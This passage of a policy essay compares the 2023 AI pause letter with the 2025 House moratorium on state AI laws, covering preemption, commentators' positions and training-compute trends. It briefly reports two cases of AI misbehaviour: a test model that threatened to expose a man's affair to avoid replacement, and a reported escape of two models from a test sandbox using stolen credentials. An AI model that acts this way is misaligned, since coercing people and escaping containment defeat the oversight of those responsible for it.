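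Barrie Tabin, who lobbies Congress for the National Conference of State Legislatures, told Vermont legislators that federal law should set a strong minimum and leave states free to add to it, an arrangement she thought the House was overturning (Tabin, 2025, *Testimony on Behalf of the National Conference of State Legislatures*). She said that states had responded to new technology faster than Congress and that some of the laws at risk had been in effect for many years. Tom Kemp, the head of California's privacy agency, told the IAPP, "This moratorium actually reduces rights that people currently have."

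Frazier and Thierer argued that the framers of the US Constitution gave Congress power over commerce between the states so that it could take the lead on such questions "even if that meant delaying substantive action". They also listed many fields, from air fares to the labelling of medicines, in which Congress had limited the states for the sake of a national market. Reason Foundation's *A moratorium on state laws targeting AI would safeguard innovation* describes a halt to state AI laws as consistent with the basic principles of American federalism.

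Both sides described real features of American law. Congress may displace state laws on interstate commerce, and until it does, states may generally legislate. Congress had not acted in 2025, so states were generally free to regulate AI. Even without a moratorium, companies could ask courts to strike down state laws that interfered too much with commerce between states. In January 2026 the Trump administration's Department of Justice set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, recounts.

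Some opponents went further and argued that the moratorium was unconstitutional. Just Security's *AI Governance Needs Federalism, Not a Federally Imposed Moratorium* (2025) argues that Congress may regulate private conduct and override conflicting state laws, but may not give orders to state legislatures. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that kept states from legalising sports betting, because it gave orders to states without regulating private conduct. The Court contrasted it with the airline deregulation law, which also restrains states but gives airlines a federal right to set their own fares. On this argument, the House moratorium resembled the betting law because it had no federal scheme for AI behind it.

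That objection is serious, though less certain than Just Security's article suggests. A court might have read the moratorium as giving AI companies a right to operate free of state AI laws, which would have brought it closer to the airline case. The 1998 ban on state internet taxes had no federal scheme behind it either, but it covered only a narrow subject. A ten-year halt on state laws covering AI in schools, hospitals, workplaces and courts would have intruded on the states much more. No court had to decide whether the moratorium was lawful, because the Senate removed it.

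### What would have replaced the state laws

Opponents said the measure would preempt state laws without providing protection. Frazier and Thierer answered that existing laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products already applied to AI, and they quoted regulators who had said so. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, had said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". States could also pass new laws if they treated AI like other technology.

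Existing law does cover many harms from AI. A lender that illegally discriminates against Black applicants can be liable whether a person or a program made the decision. But Amba Kak of AI Now told the House that traditional consumer protection laws could not deal with every harm specific to AI. A simple example is leaving people unaware that they are talking to a machine. Fraud law might cover some of these deceptions, but it would not specify in advance what a company must disclose. Frazier and Thierer themselves conceded that AI had "amplified and accelerated" harms that existing law addresses, and mentioned a lawsuit over a young user's suicide.

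Their advice to the states was also flawed. They suggested that instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for *all* automated decision systems that lenders use. The House text would probably have blocked that law too, because it restricted laws on automated decision systems by name, whether or not the systems used AI. Steve Elkins, a Minnesota legislator, expected it to block the profiling provisions of his state's privacy law, even though they don't contain the words "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, a former Oklahoma legislator who also opposed the moratorium, thought privacy laws would survive.

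A national law would have met most of these objections, and supporters said the moratorium would help produce one. Rinehart argued that state laws let members of Congress avoid hard decisions, because they can point to the states as already dealing with the problem. Without those laws, the argument went, the pressure would fall on Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork was bad for business and consumers. But she said a moratorium would give Congress even less reason to legislate, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican AI moratorium doesn't block consumer protection claims* (2025).

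Privacy is the closest test of the two predictions, and it supports neither. Congress has not passed a general privacy law since California passed its own in 2018, as Rinehart's theory would predict, but it also failed to pass one in the years before, when no state had such a law. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who wrote his state's AI law, did not want to rely on Congress, which he thought was "still quite a ways away" from protecting his constituents. Supporters could point to the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. The House had just passed it by 409 votes to 2, but it addressed one narrow problem on which almost everyone agreed.

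After the moratorium failed, its supporters put more weight on a national law. Trump called in November 2025 for "one Federal Standard", and Obernolte was soon arguing that Congress should "go first" with common guardrails that worked alongside state law. In a June 2026 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the state lawmakers opposed a new bill that would preempt certain state AI laws for three years, and again complained that Congress would "freeze" what the states had done. That August, the Fortune commentary *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) was still urging Congress to pass a framework, and blamed the fight over state laws for using up the political effort needed to pass one.

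## People who took a side on both

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, opposed the AI pause and supported the moratorium on state AI laws. In March 2023 he called the pause letter's request a "terrible idea". According to Kahn, he wrote that having governments pause "emerging technologies they don't understand" would be anti-competitive, set "a terrible precedent" and be "awful innovation policy". In July 2025 he was disappointed that Congress had passed the budget bill a week earlier without the state-law moratorium. He wrote in *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation* (Ng, 2025) that a moratorium "would have bought more time for regulators" to work out the realistic risks and rewards of AI.

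The Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in AI development in 2023, campaigned against the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. It released a video advertisement opposing the measure, and its newsletter *Senate Rejects Ban on AI Regulation* (2025) warned that the measure would prohibit "local protections that keep our families, jobs, and communities safe". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, called the moratorium a "Big Tech power grab".

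Gary Marcus also supported the pause and opposed the ban on state laws. When he signed the pause letter, he wrote that people "should proceed with caution" until they understood the risks and benefits better. In November 2025, as the White House looked for another way to restrain the states, Marcus (2025) wrote that a moratorium on state regulation "was and is, a terrible idea". Ng had used the words "terrible idea" about the pause.

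Like Ng, Adam Thierer opposed the pause and supported the ban on state laws. In *Stop the AI Pause*, an April 2023 essay for the R Street Institute, he and two co-authors wrote that the pause "we are most in need of is one on dystopian AI thinking". In *On Pausing AI*, a 2023 post on his blog, Technology Liberation Front, he promised to show how to make AI safe without "unworkable 'pauses'". Two years later he welcomed the House measure because it would "give this market time to grow", according to R Street's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*.

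Some organisations have a similar record. Richards (2023), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued against the pause, and in 2025 the Chamber published a coalition letter supporting the state-law moratorium (cited in Gundani, 2025). The magazine Reason ran "Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research" (Reason, 2023) and, in May 2025, Kevin Frazier's "A 10-Year Pause on State AI Laws Is the Smart Move" (cited in Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). The two articles had different authors, so they show the magazine's leanings more than any one person's change of tone.

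Elon Musk, the pause letter's most famous signatory, does not seem to have taken a public position on the state-law moratorium.

### Stop and learn first

Supporters of each moratorium argued that a group was about to do something with large consequences that it did not understand, and that it should stop until it understood more. The group was the AI laboratories in 2023 and the state legislatures in 2025. Both sets of supporters also complained about speed. The Future of Life Institute described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, and Will Rinehart, writing for AEI, was troubled by the "breakneck speed at which states are rushing to pass AI legislation". An article in the National Law Review even called the lack of a comprehensive federal AI law "a deliberate pause" that gave the country time for a national conversation.

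If ignorance about AI is a reason to stop, it applies to both laboratories and legislatures. Anyone who wants only one of them to stop needs a further reason, and their position depends mostly on that reason.

Ng's two statements both follow from the rule that a government should leave alone what it does not understand, though they may look inconsistent. In 2023 he thought that governments which did not understand AI should not halt it, and in 2025 he thought they should not regulate it either. The 2025 ban would have let Congress restrain the states, which Ng thought had fewer resources than the federal government for understanding AI, without restraining the technology.

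Ng's case for halting the states depended on how little anyone knew about AI, which could also be a reason to restrain the laboratories. The Future of Life Institute had claimed that even the builders of these systems could not understand or reliably control them. Ng answered that the benefits were already visible, in fields such as education and health care, and that fears of an AI takeover were "ill-founded". He may have been right, but his case for letting the laboratories continue depended on a claim to know something about the risks.

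Both camps wanted time for learning, and each expected the results to support its own position. Ng said that in many governments, regulators learn more about a new technology over time and relax. Before then, companies can exaggerate its benefits or dangers without anyone checking, and some use the fear to get rules that hurt their competitors. As an example, he said the Senate's AI Insight Forum, in which he took part, had come to dismiss fears of an AI takeover. Tegmark's written statement for the same forum had put the burden of proof on developers, and the Future of Life Institute expected a period of learning to produce regulators, audits and liability.

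Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of the two moratoria. Thierer came closest. He twice used the word "pause" against the people who had asked for one, first in 2023 and again in his 2024 proposal for a learning period, but both pieces predate the House bill. Tech Policy Press' *Proposed Moratorium on US State AI Laws is Short-Sighted and Ill-Conceived* calls it an "irony" that Congress wanted guardrails against state regulation when it should have been working on guardrails for AI. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the mood of Congress in 2023 and 2025, and calls the earlier debate "far more fear-based". Jewish World Review's *Data center myopathy*, a column from April 2026, compares the pause letter with a proposed moratorium on data centres.

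### Harm that cannot be undone

The Future of Life Institute's two positions would be consistent under the principle that people should stop first where a mistake would be permanent. On this view, the institute was right to want a halt to the largest training runs, because nobody can recall an AI system that has escaped human control. It had no similar reason to want a halt to state laws, since legislators can repeal a bad one.

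The Future of Life Institute had a precedent for such a halt. In the early 1970s, biologists feared the hazards of recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and stopped some experiments with it. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, scientists and government experts agreed to prohibit certain experiments and wrote safety rules for others. In its 2023 FAQs, the institute credited this with "huge progress in biotechnology" because it had built trust between scientists and the public.

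Ng thought the biologists had been right but the comparison was wrong. In an online discussion with Yann LeCun in April 2023, he argued that a new virus could escape a laboratory and no government could then switch it off, whereas a government could order an AI company to shut down its servers.

That is a fair answer for a model that runs only on its developer's machines. It fails for open models, because anyone can download and run them and the developer cannot take them back. Ng strongly supports open models, and one of his main complaints about state AI bills in 2025 was that the bills would hamper these models. He could still argue that no open model was dangerous enough to matter, but not that its developer could switch it off.

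Critics have since pointed to the absence of a disaster. A Jewish World Review columnist wrote that "nothing fundamentally broke," and in June 2026 the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) observed that "humans are still around". This counts against anyone who expected a catastrophe within months. It is weaker evidence against the pause letter, whose signatories wanted caution about a possible danger from systems well beyond those of 2023. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw, and used stolen credentials to break into another company's systems. The breach was not irreversible, but it makes loss of control harder to dismiss as a fantasy.

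Supporters of the state-law moratorium might turn the principle around and say that bad rules are the harm that lasts. Ng came close to this. He argued that lobbyists are most likely to win anti-competitive rules while a technology is "new and poorly understood", and a start-up that closes because of such a rule does not reopen when legislators repeal it. But his own examples are of governments correcting themselves with no moratorium in force. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the bill on the largest AI models. Texas legislators cut their AI bill back heavily before the governor signed it. The European Union, Ng wrote, relaxed some of its AI Act after regulators realised that many of its protections did not help.

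The principle also covers only part of the Future of Life Institute's own campaign. In 2025 the institute talked mostly about families, jobs and local communities. Jason Van Beek, its chief government affairs officer, said that under the measure "a nail salon in D.C." would face more rules than the AI companies. Most of the laws at stake, such as Utah's requirement to disclose the use of a chatbot, had little to do with losing control of civilisation. A fear of permanent harm is a good reason to defend a bill like SB 1047, but the institute needed a different argument to defend Utah's law.

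### Uses and research

Ng's stated principle was that governments should regulate the applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He wrote that SB 1047 was like holding the maker of a hammer liable for what somebody did with it. He was content with laws against non-consensual fake pornography and misleading marketing because they address particular uses. LeCun had drawn much the same line in 2023, between products and research.

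This explains why Ng opposed the pause, which would have stopped the development of a technology regardless of its use. It also explains why he disliked SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, which were both aimed at the developers of the most powerful models.

It does not explain Ng's regret at losing the House's moratorium. The House clause did not distinguish between laws on technology and laws on uses, and its definition of automated decision systems targeted uses, such as scoring a loan application. Ng praised the final Texas law because it "focuses on specific application areas", but the House text would probably have kept Texas from enforcing much of that law. A ban on fake pornography would have survived if it carried criminal penalties, but a purely civil one might not have.

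Ng seems to have noticed the difficulty. Near the end of his letter he conceded that a ten-year blanket moratorium was perhaps "a step too far", and suggested one of about two years that covered "only the most problematic regulatory proposals". That version fits his principle well, but it is much more limited than the measure whose defeat he regretted.

Thierer's equivalent was about timing. He and his co-authors wrote in their 2023 essay that existing law already governed AI, through civil rights statutes, product recalls and the courts, and that new regulatory tools could follow "as actual, rather than anticipated, problems arise". This is a good argument against the pause letter, which was mostly about problems that had not happened yet.

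This reasoning is awkward for Thierer when applied to 2025, for two reasons. The patchwork of state laws was mostly an anticipated problem, and the House measure would have prevented states from using new tools even against actual problems, unless those tools fitted its exceptions. Thierer could reply that Congress remained free to act, and that a national market needs protection before 50 states divide it up. But then he is willing to act early against one kind of anticipated harm and not another, based on how likely and how serious he thinks each one is.

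His position is more consistent if it rests on liberty. Thierer described the moratorium on state laws as protecting "the free flow of algorithmic commerce and speech". If people should be free to build and sell software unless a government can justify stopping them, then a halt to training needs a justification and a halt to regulation mostly does not. Both of his positions follow from that principle, regardless of how well anyone understands AI. Readers who put the burden of proof on developers, as the Future of Life Institute did, will not accept the principle.

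### Private activity and public protection

People who signed the pause letter and opposed the state-law moratorium could argue that a pause would have stopped a few companies from doing something risky, whereas the moratorium would have stopped state governments from protecting people against it. A person can hold both positions without contradiction, just as one can want a factory to stop dumping chemicals and also want inspectors to keep working.

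Marcus's statements fit this best. He never thought language models were close to human-level intelligence, and in 2023 he said he was worried at least as much about short-term risks as long-term ones. He complained that companies were rushing unreliable systems to the public while "governance basically doesn't exist yet". In the same post, *The Open Letter Controversy*, he defended the letter as a request for "a brief pause on one very specific project" and called the idea of exempting AI from regulation "absurd". Two years later the House voted for a ban on state AI laws, which he regarded as close to such an exemption.

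In May 2025 he co-wrote an open letter with Gonzalez, Hester and other state legislators, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off at the Knees*. They answered Frazier and Thierer by name, and accused them of offering "a false choice" between one coherent federal law and a patchwork of state laws. They argued that the real choice was between state laws and "essentially zero enduring federal AI law". They also doubted that regulation would affect the race with China, because both countries were building similar models with similar methods and would end up roughly level.

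The point about the false choice is good, since the House bill contained no federal AI standard. The rest of the letter is less careful. It dismisses the cost of regulation as "trivial for trillion dollar companies", which ignores the start-ups that the moratorium's supporters said they were worried about. It also claims that the measure would undo "literally every bit" of state privacy law, which even Senator Cantwell did not expect. *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025), a shorter version of the letter, repeats the claim about privacy.

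Another weakness of the principle is that it works only for laws that do protect people. Ng denied that most of them did, and he judged the net effect of the regulations proposed so far to be negative. Settling that disagreement would require reading the particular laws. Utah's disclosure rule and SB 1047 might well differ in whether they protect people, but a blanket halt and a blanket defence of the states both treat them alike.

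Marcus and his co-authors objected to halting state protections before anything had replaced them. They appealed to the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, but they were not defending state power for its own sake. They wrote "more power to them" if Washington wanted to pass a comprehensive AI or privacy law "with teeth".

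### Dario Amodei

The head of Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, and he opposed the state-law moratorium. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reports that he called the ten-year halt "far too blunt an instrument" in a June 2025 essay in *The New York Times*. He found the motives behind it "understandable", including the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws and compete with China. But he believed AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". Without a federal plan, he argued, the moratorium would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

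He proposed disclosure instead of a halt. Federal law would require AI developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to say what they had done about the risks they found. He gave an example from Anthropic's own tests, in which a model threatened to reveal a man's affair unless the man dropped a plan to replace it. Meanwhile, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which a national standard could later supersede. This would have addressed much of the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and it is fairly close to Ng's fallback of a short moratorium on only the worst bills.

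Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* argued that Amodei's proposal would protect Anthropic from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic already published such test results voluntarily and could have followed the rule easily. But this does not show that the rule was bad, and having to publish test results would burden a rival far less than needing a licence or facing a ban.

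A year later Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained why he had wanted transparency first. In 2023 and 2024 he could see that AI might become dangerous, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Rules written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, and that concern was why he had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. This is close to Ng's argument, but Amodei did not expect regulators to learn much by waiting. He thought they would learn if companies had to give them information, which requires a law, and Anthropic supported the RAISE Act that Ng had criticised.

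What Amodei learned also moved him in the direction Ng had not predicted. By 2026 he thought "the risks are clearly here" and wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models, with the government able to block their release.

Amodei's record on pausing is less consistent. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the release of its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe, though this did not delay training. A commenter on *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, a forum post about a 2025 interview, noted that he now said he did not advocate a pause and thought one impossible, although Anthropic had written in March 2023 that it might be necessary to halt AI progress.

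In June 2026 two of his colleagues, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, wrote that the world would benefit from having an "option to slow or temporarily pause" the most advanced AI development, according to Quartz (2026). Their reason was that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. They also warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026). In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" and suspected that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed.

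The Internet Governance Project treated Anthropic's proposal as a repeat of the 2023 letter. The two share a worry about losing control and a condition that all the leading laboratories take part. But the Future of Life Institute had asked the laboratories to stop immediately, while Anthropic wanted a way for them to stop later if they ever agreed that they should.

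## What each would have kept the same and what it would have changed

"Keeping things as they are" can mean at least four different things, and each gives a different baseline for judging the two moratoria:

- *Conditions on the day* are whatever exists when somebody makes the proposal. In March 2023 these were the AI systems that people could use, and in May 2025 they were the AI laws that states were enforcing.
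- *The current rate of change* is the speed at which those conditions were already changing, as laboratories trained larger models and legislatures passed more laws.
- *Authority to decide* is the existing division of power over a question, for instance between companies and governments, or between Congress and the states.
- *What happens if nobody acts* is the course events would take without the proposal. It can differ from the current rate of change, because trends slow down and people correct their own mistakes.

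The table applies these baselines to the pause letter, the state-law moratorium as the House passed it, and a halt on new state laws only, which is close to what Adam Thierer first proposed.

| Baseline | Pause letter | House text | Halt on new state laws only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Conditions on the day** | Kept. GPT-4 and every other released system would have stayed in use. | Changed. States would have had to stop enforcing some laws already in force. | Kept. States would have gone on enforcing the laws they had. |
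| **Current rate of change** | Changed for the largest training runs, which were growing four- to fivefold a year. Other research would have continued. | Changed for state law, since the number of enforceable AI laws would have fallen. AI companies could have kept their pace. | Changed for state law, since the number of AI laws would have stopped growing. AI companies could have kept their pace. |
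| **Authority to decide** | Kept if laboratories paused voluntarily. Changed if governments made them. | Changed. States would have lost a power they were using, though Congress already had the right to take it. | Changed, but only for future laws. |
| **What happens if nobody acts** | Changed. Laboratories would otherwise have trained larger models. | Changed. States would otherwise have enforced their laws and passed more. | Changed. States would otherwise have passed more laws. |

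### Systems and laws already in use

A pause would have made almost no difference to people already using AI, whereas the House text would have changed conditions on the day it became law, though it is hard to say by how much. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) cites at least 200 automation-related laws, ranging from bans on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people) to rules for self-driving vehicles. That figure comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the measure.

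That is probably too high for the House text. The analysis announced in Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* covered the Senate version. As Haykel points out, that version lacked the House's exception for laws with criminal penalties, and many deepfake laws are criminal. On the other hand, Public Citizen called its list preliminary and incomplete.

Hayden (2026) gives a narrower count in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, in 12 states, contained rules specifically for the companies that develop or use AI. Another 43 were budget measures, such as funding for AI courses at public universities, and the House text would not have affected them.

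Some of those 33 laws came after the House vote, so fewer existed in May 2025. But the House text also covered parts of laws that are not mainly about AI. Cantwell lists 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling, meaning automated predictions about things like their health or finances. A fair estimate for the House text is therefore between a few dozen and 200 laws, depending mostly on how courts would have treated the privacy and deepfake laws.

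Not all of these laws were in force. Forty state attorneys general warned of the effect on "hundreds of existing and pending state laws", in a letter quoted by Tech Oversight (2025), but the two need separating here. Colorado's law had yet to take effect, and two Californian laws on AI transparency were not due to start until January 2026, so blocking them would have changed nothing immediately. The laws already in force included Utah's disclosure rule and perhaps Maine's 2021 limits on facial recognition by public officials, which Haykel thought the moratorium might void. The laws people would have lost at once were mostly narrower than Colorado's.

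Supporters had a good answer to any count of this kind, which was that general law would have survived. Frazier and Thierer quoted 2024 advice from the Massachusetts attorney general that the state's existing consumer protection, discrimination and data security laws applied to AI "just as they would in any other context". Hayden, who thinks the fear of a patchwork is exaggerated, partly supports them. He writes that laws against discrimination by algorithms at best repeat that what is already illegal remains illegal when done with AI. Suspending such a law removes less protection than the count alone suggests.

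But several of the laws at risk had no general equivalent. North Dakota, for example, requires a human to review an insurer's decision on whether to approve a treatment in advance, so that AI alone does not decide. An insurer that skipped the review would not necessarily be committing fraud or discriminating against anyone. Suspending the AI law would have left no other law imposing duties like this one. The supporters' answer therefore accounts for only part of the change that the House text would have made.

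### How fast things were already changing

Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or 21 trillion trillion. The estimate is rough because Epoch based it on the hardware OpenAI probably used and how long training probably lasted.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs were growing four- to fivefold a year. That is a factor of 2 to 2.2 every six months, the square root of the annual rate. A six-month pause would have held the largest run at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations when the trend pointed to between 4.2 × 10²⁵ and 4.7 × 10²⁵, so laboratories would have forgone roughly one doubling.

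Google released Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. Epoch estimates that training it took 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations, 2.4 times as many as GPT-4. In May 2024, these were still the two largest models for which Epoch had estimates. As far as outsiders can tell, then, a six-month pause would mainly have delayed Gemini Ultra.

The Future of Life Institute replied to those who called a pause drastic that the race was itself a change. The letter dated the race to "recent months", which Epoch's figures do not support. Training computation for notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Epoch started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and calculated that if growth had continued, the largest training run by March 2023 would have used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 falls inside that range. Epoch could not rule out some acceleration, but the laboratories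 seem to have been scaling up at about their usual rate.

A better version of the argument is that a steady rate of growth does not mean steady conditions. GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, less than three years later, and the same rate would multiply the total again over the next three years. The Future of Life Institute complained in its FAQs that AI progress was "forcing our societies to adapt with incredible speed". People who have to adapt to new systems do not experience exponential growth as stability. This is a fair reply to Ronald Bailey and others who treated continued development as the normal state of affairs, but a pause would still have kept only the systems themselves the same.

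Supporters of the state-law moratorium made a similar complaint about legislatures. Thierer told the House working group that 743 AI bills had appeared across the country in 2024, and more than 900 in 2025 by the end of March. The monthly average rose from about 62 to about 300.

This comparison is misleading, because many state legislatures do most of their business early in the year. At the pace of early 2025, the year would have ended with about 3,600 bills. MultiState's *Congress’ Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws* (2025), a newsletter from a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 1,009 by mid-May, and Hayden gives the firm's later total for 2025 as 1,136. The firm counted 635 in 2024, so the number of bills still grew fast, by about 80 per cent.

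Most bills fail, however, and companies have to obey only the ones that pass. By MultiState's count, states enacted 99 AI-related laws in 2024 and 136 in 2025, a rise of 37 per cent. Thierer could rightly answer that one law like Colorado's can cost companies more than dozens of minor ones. But if so, the number of bills, which he and other supporters repeatedly cited, is a poor measure of the problem.

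### What a cap on training size leaves free

The Future of Life Institute suggested computation as a stand-in for a model's power because a laboratory or a regulator can estimate the computation for a training run before it starts, while nobody can be sure how capable a model will be until it exists. But a cap on computation would not have held AI's abilities at GPT-4's level, because laboratories can also improve models in other ways.

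They can use better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same amount of computation. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. If the largest training runs had grown fourfold a year from GPT-4 onwards, they would have reached about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations by March 2026, at least 13 times as many as those Claude models used.

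Laboratories can also have a finished model do more computation for each answer, so that it works through the problem in steps. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that most new laws on advanced AI assumed that progress came from larger training runs, just as companies were turning to this kind of "reasoning". Epoch AI later found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Epoch AI still put the growth of training computation at roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so capabilities seem to have improved faster without faster growth in training runs.

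None of this was obvious in March 2023. In a 2024 study, Epoch attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to increases in scale. If that had remained true, a cap on size would have stopped most of the improvement. The progress still possible under the cap might also have been small over only six months.

Another point in the cap's favour is that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A cap on size would have denied laboratories whatever gains appear only above it. But a cap at GPT-4's level was high by 2023 standards, and everything that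 worked below it would have remained available. How much a size cap slows the growth of AI's abilities depends on how much of the progress comes from scale at the time.

People who want to slow AI down have since looked for better measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model has learned to predict text in the first stage of its training. This would account for better algorithms as well as larger runs, at least in that stage. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A laboratory could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models much better at both.

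*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the research itself. AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would move computing power from research on new capabilities to safety work and serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year.

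A limit like that would come closer to keeping AI's abilities at their existing level, but it would also restrict the ordinary research that the Future of Life Institute promised in 2023 to leave alone. A cap on training size was a compromise between preserving that level of ability and preserving freedom of research.

### Who had the power to decide

In 2023 the laboratories decided what they trained. The letter's signatories asked them to pause voluntarily, a small change that would have left this decision with them, since they could have refused or resumed training whenever they liked. As a fallback, the signatories asked governments to impose a moratorium, a large change that would have taken the decision away from the laboratories.

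The House text contained only a large change. It would have shifted to the federal level both the authority to regulate and what Frazier and Thierer called "the decision not to regulate specifically". That matters because Congress was not planning to regulate much. The Brennan Center, a liberal law institute, called the measure an "atypical overreach", noting that when Congress overrode the states on aviation, copyright or the safety of medical devices, it wrote federal rules to replace theirs. The 1998 ban on state internet taxes is an exception, but it was much narrower.

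Thierer answered that the states were the ones taking power, and he urged Congress not to let them "usurp Congress’ authority by dictating the terms of interstate commerce". His argument has some merit. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* credits laws such as Colorado's with shaping business practices and giving policymakers early models for regulation. A company may find it easier to follow one state's rules everywhere than to run a separate version of its product for that state, so people in Ohio can end up living with decisions made by legislators in Colorado or California, whom they cannot vote for.

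This answer is strongest for laws on the development of the most powerful models, because a laboratory cannot sensibly train a different model for each state. It is weak for a law like Utah's, because a company can tell customers in Utah that they are talking to a machine without telling customers in Ohio. The House text treated both kinds of law alike, and would have taken from the states decisions they had been making in practice.

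### If nobody had acted

Both proposals would have changed what was going to happen without them, so neither side could truthfully say that its halt preserved the status quo in that sense. What would have happened without them is still a useful baseline for judging how large each change would have been. Because both proposals failed, later events show roughly what each would have prevented, although the arguments over them may have influenced some people's decisions.

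After the pause letter, laboratories kept building larger models. By 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. The largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, or about 22 times as many as GPT-4. A six-month pause would have delayed these models, but only a much longer one would have prevented them.

State legislatures also kept passing AI laws. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025) found that 26 of the 136 AI-related laws states had enacted in 2025 placed any mandate on private companies that develop or use AI. Most of those mandates were narrow. Five were about health care, and others dealt with chatbots, sexual deepfakes or prices set by algorithms. The other 110 laws mostly covered governments' own use of AI or the making and spreading of deepfakes, or contained no mandate.

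These numbers seem to contradict predictions of chaos. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was still complaining in 2026 of "fifty different directions", and Hayden replied that the states seemed to share very similar concerns. Some legislators had also softened their plans. Colorado postponed enforcement of its law to the end of June 2026, and Connecticut's senate removed many of the documentation requirements from its main AI bill.

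Supporters of the moratorium had warned above all that states would regulate the most powerful models, and they were right. Soon after the moratorium failed, California passed SB 53, which requires the developers of such models to report on their safety practices. New York's RAISE Act went further, forbidding developers to release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also requires them to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Whether these laws are good or bad, two states now regulate developers whose products people use everywhere. The House text would have stopped both states from enforcing the laws, and so would a narrower moratorium covering only new state laws.

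### The closer mirror

A legal counterpart to the pause letter would stop new AI laws and leave existing ones in force. Congress has tried something like this before. Thierer cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, which limited federal regulation of the new human spaceflight business for a period that now runs until 2028.

The House text went much further than the pause letter. A pause letter written on the House text's pattern would have asked laboratories to stop training larger models and also to switch off most of the systems already in use, apart from a list of exceptions. The Future of Life Institute never proposed that, and hardly anyone would have accepted that such a request kept things as they were.

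Supporters of the House text had a sensible argument for including existing laws, though it was an argument for changing the law. If the problem is that companies face different rules in different states, halting only new laws would preserve the existing differences for as long as the halt lasted.

Even a halt on new laws would not have matched the pause letter exactly, for three reasons. One is that the letter was aimed at training, so a laboratory could still have released a model it had already finished. By analogy, a law that a state had already passed should have been allowed to take effect, but Thierer wanted Colorado's law stopped.

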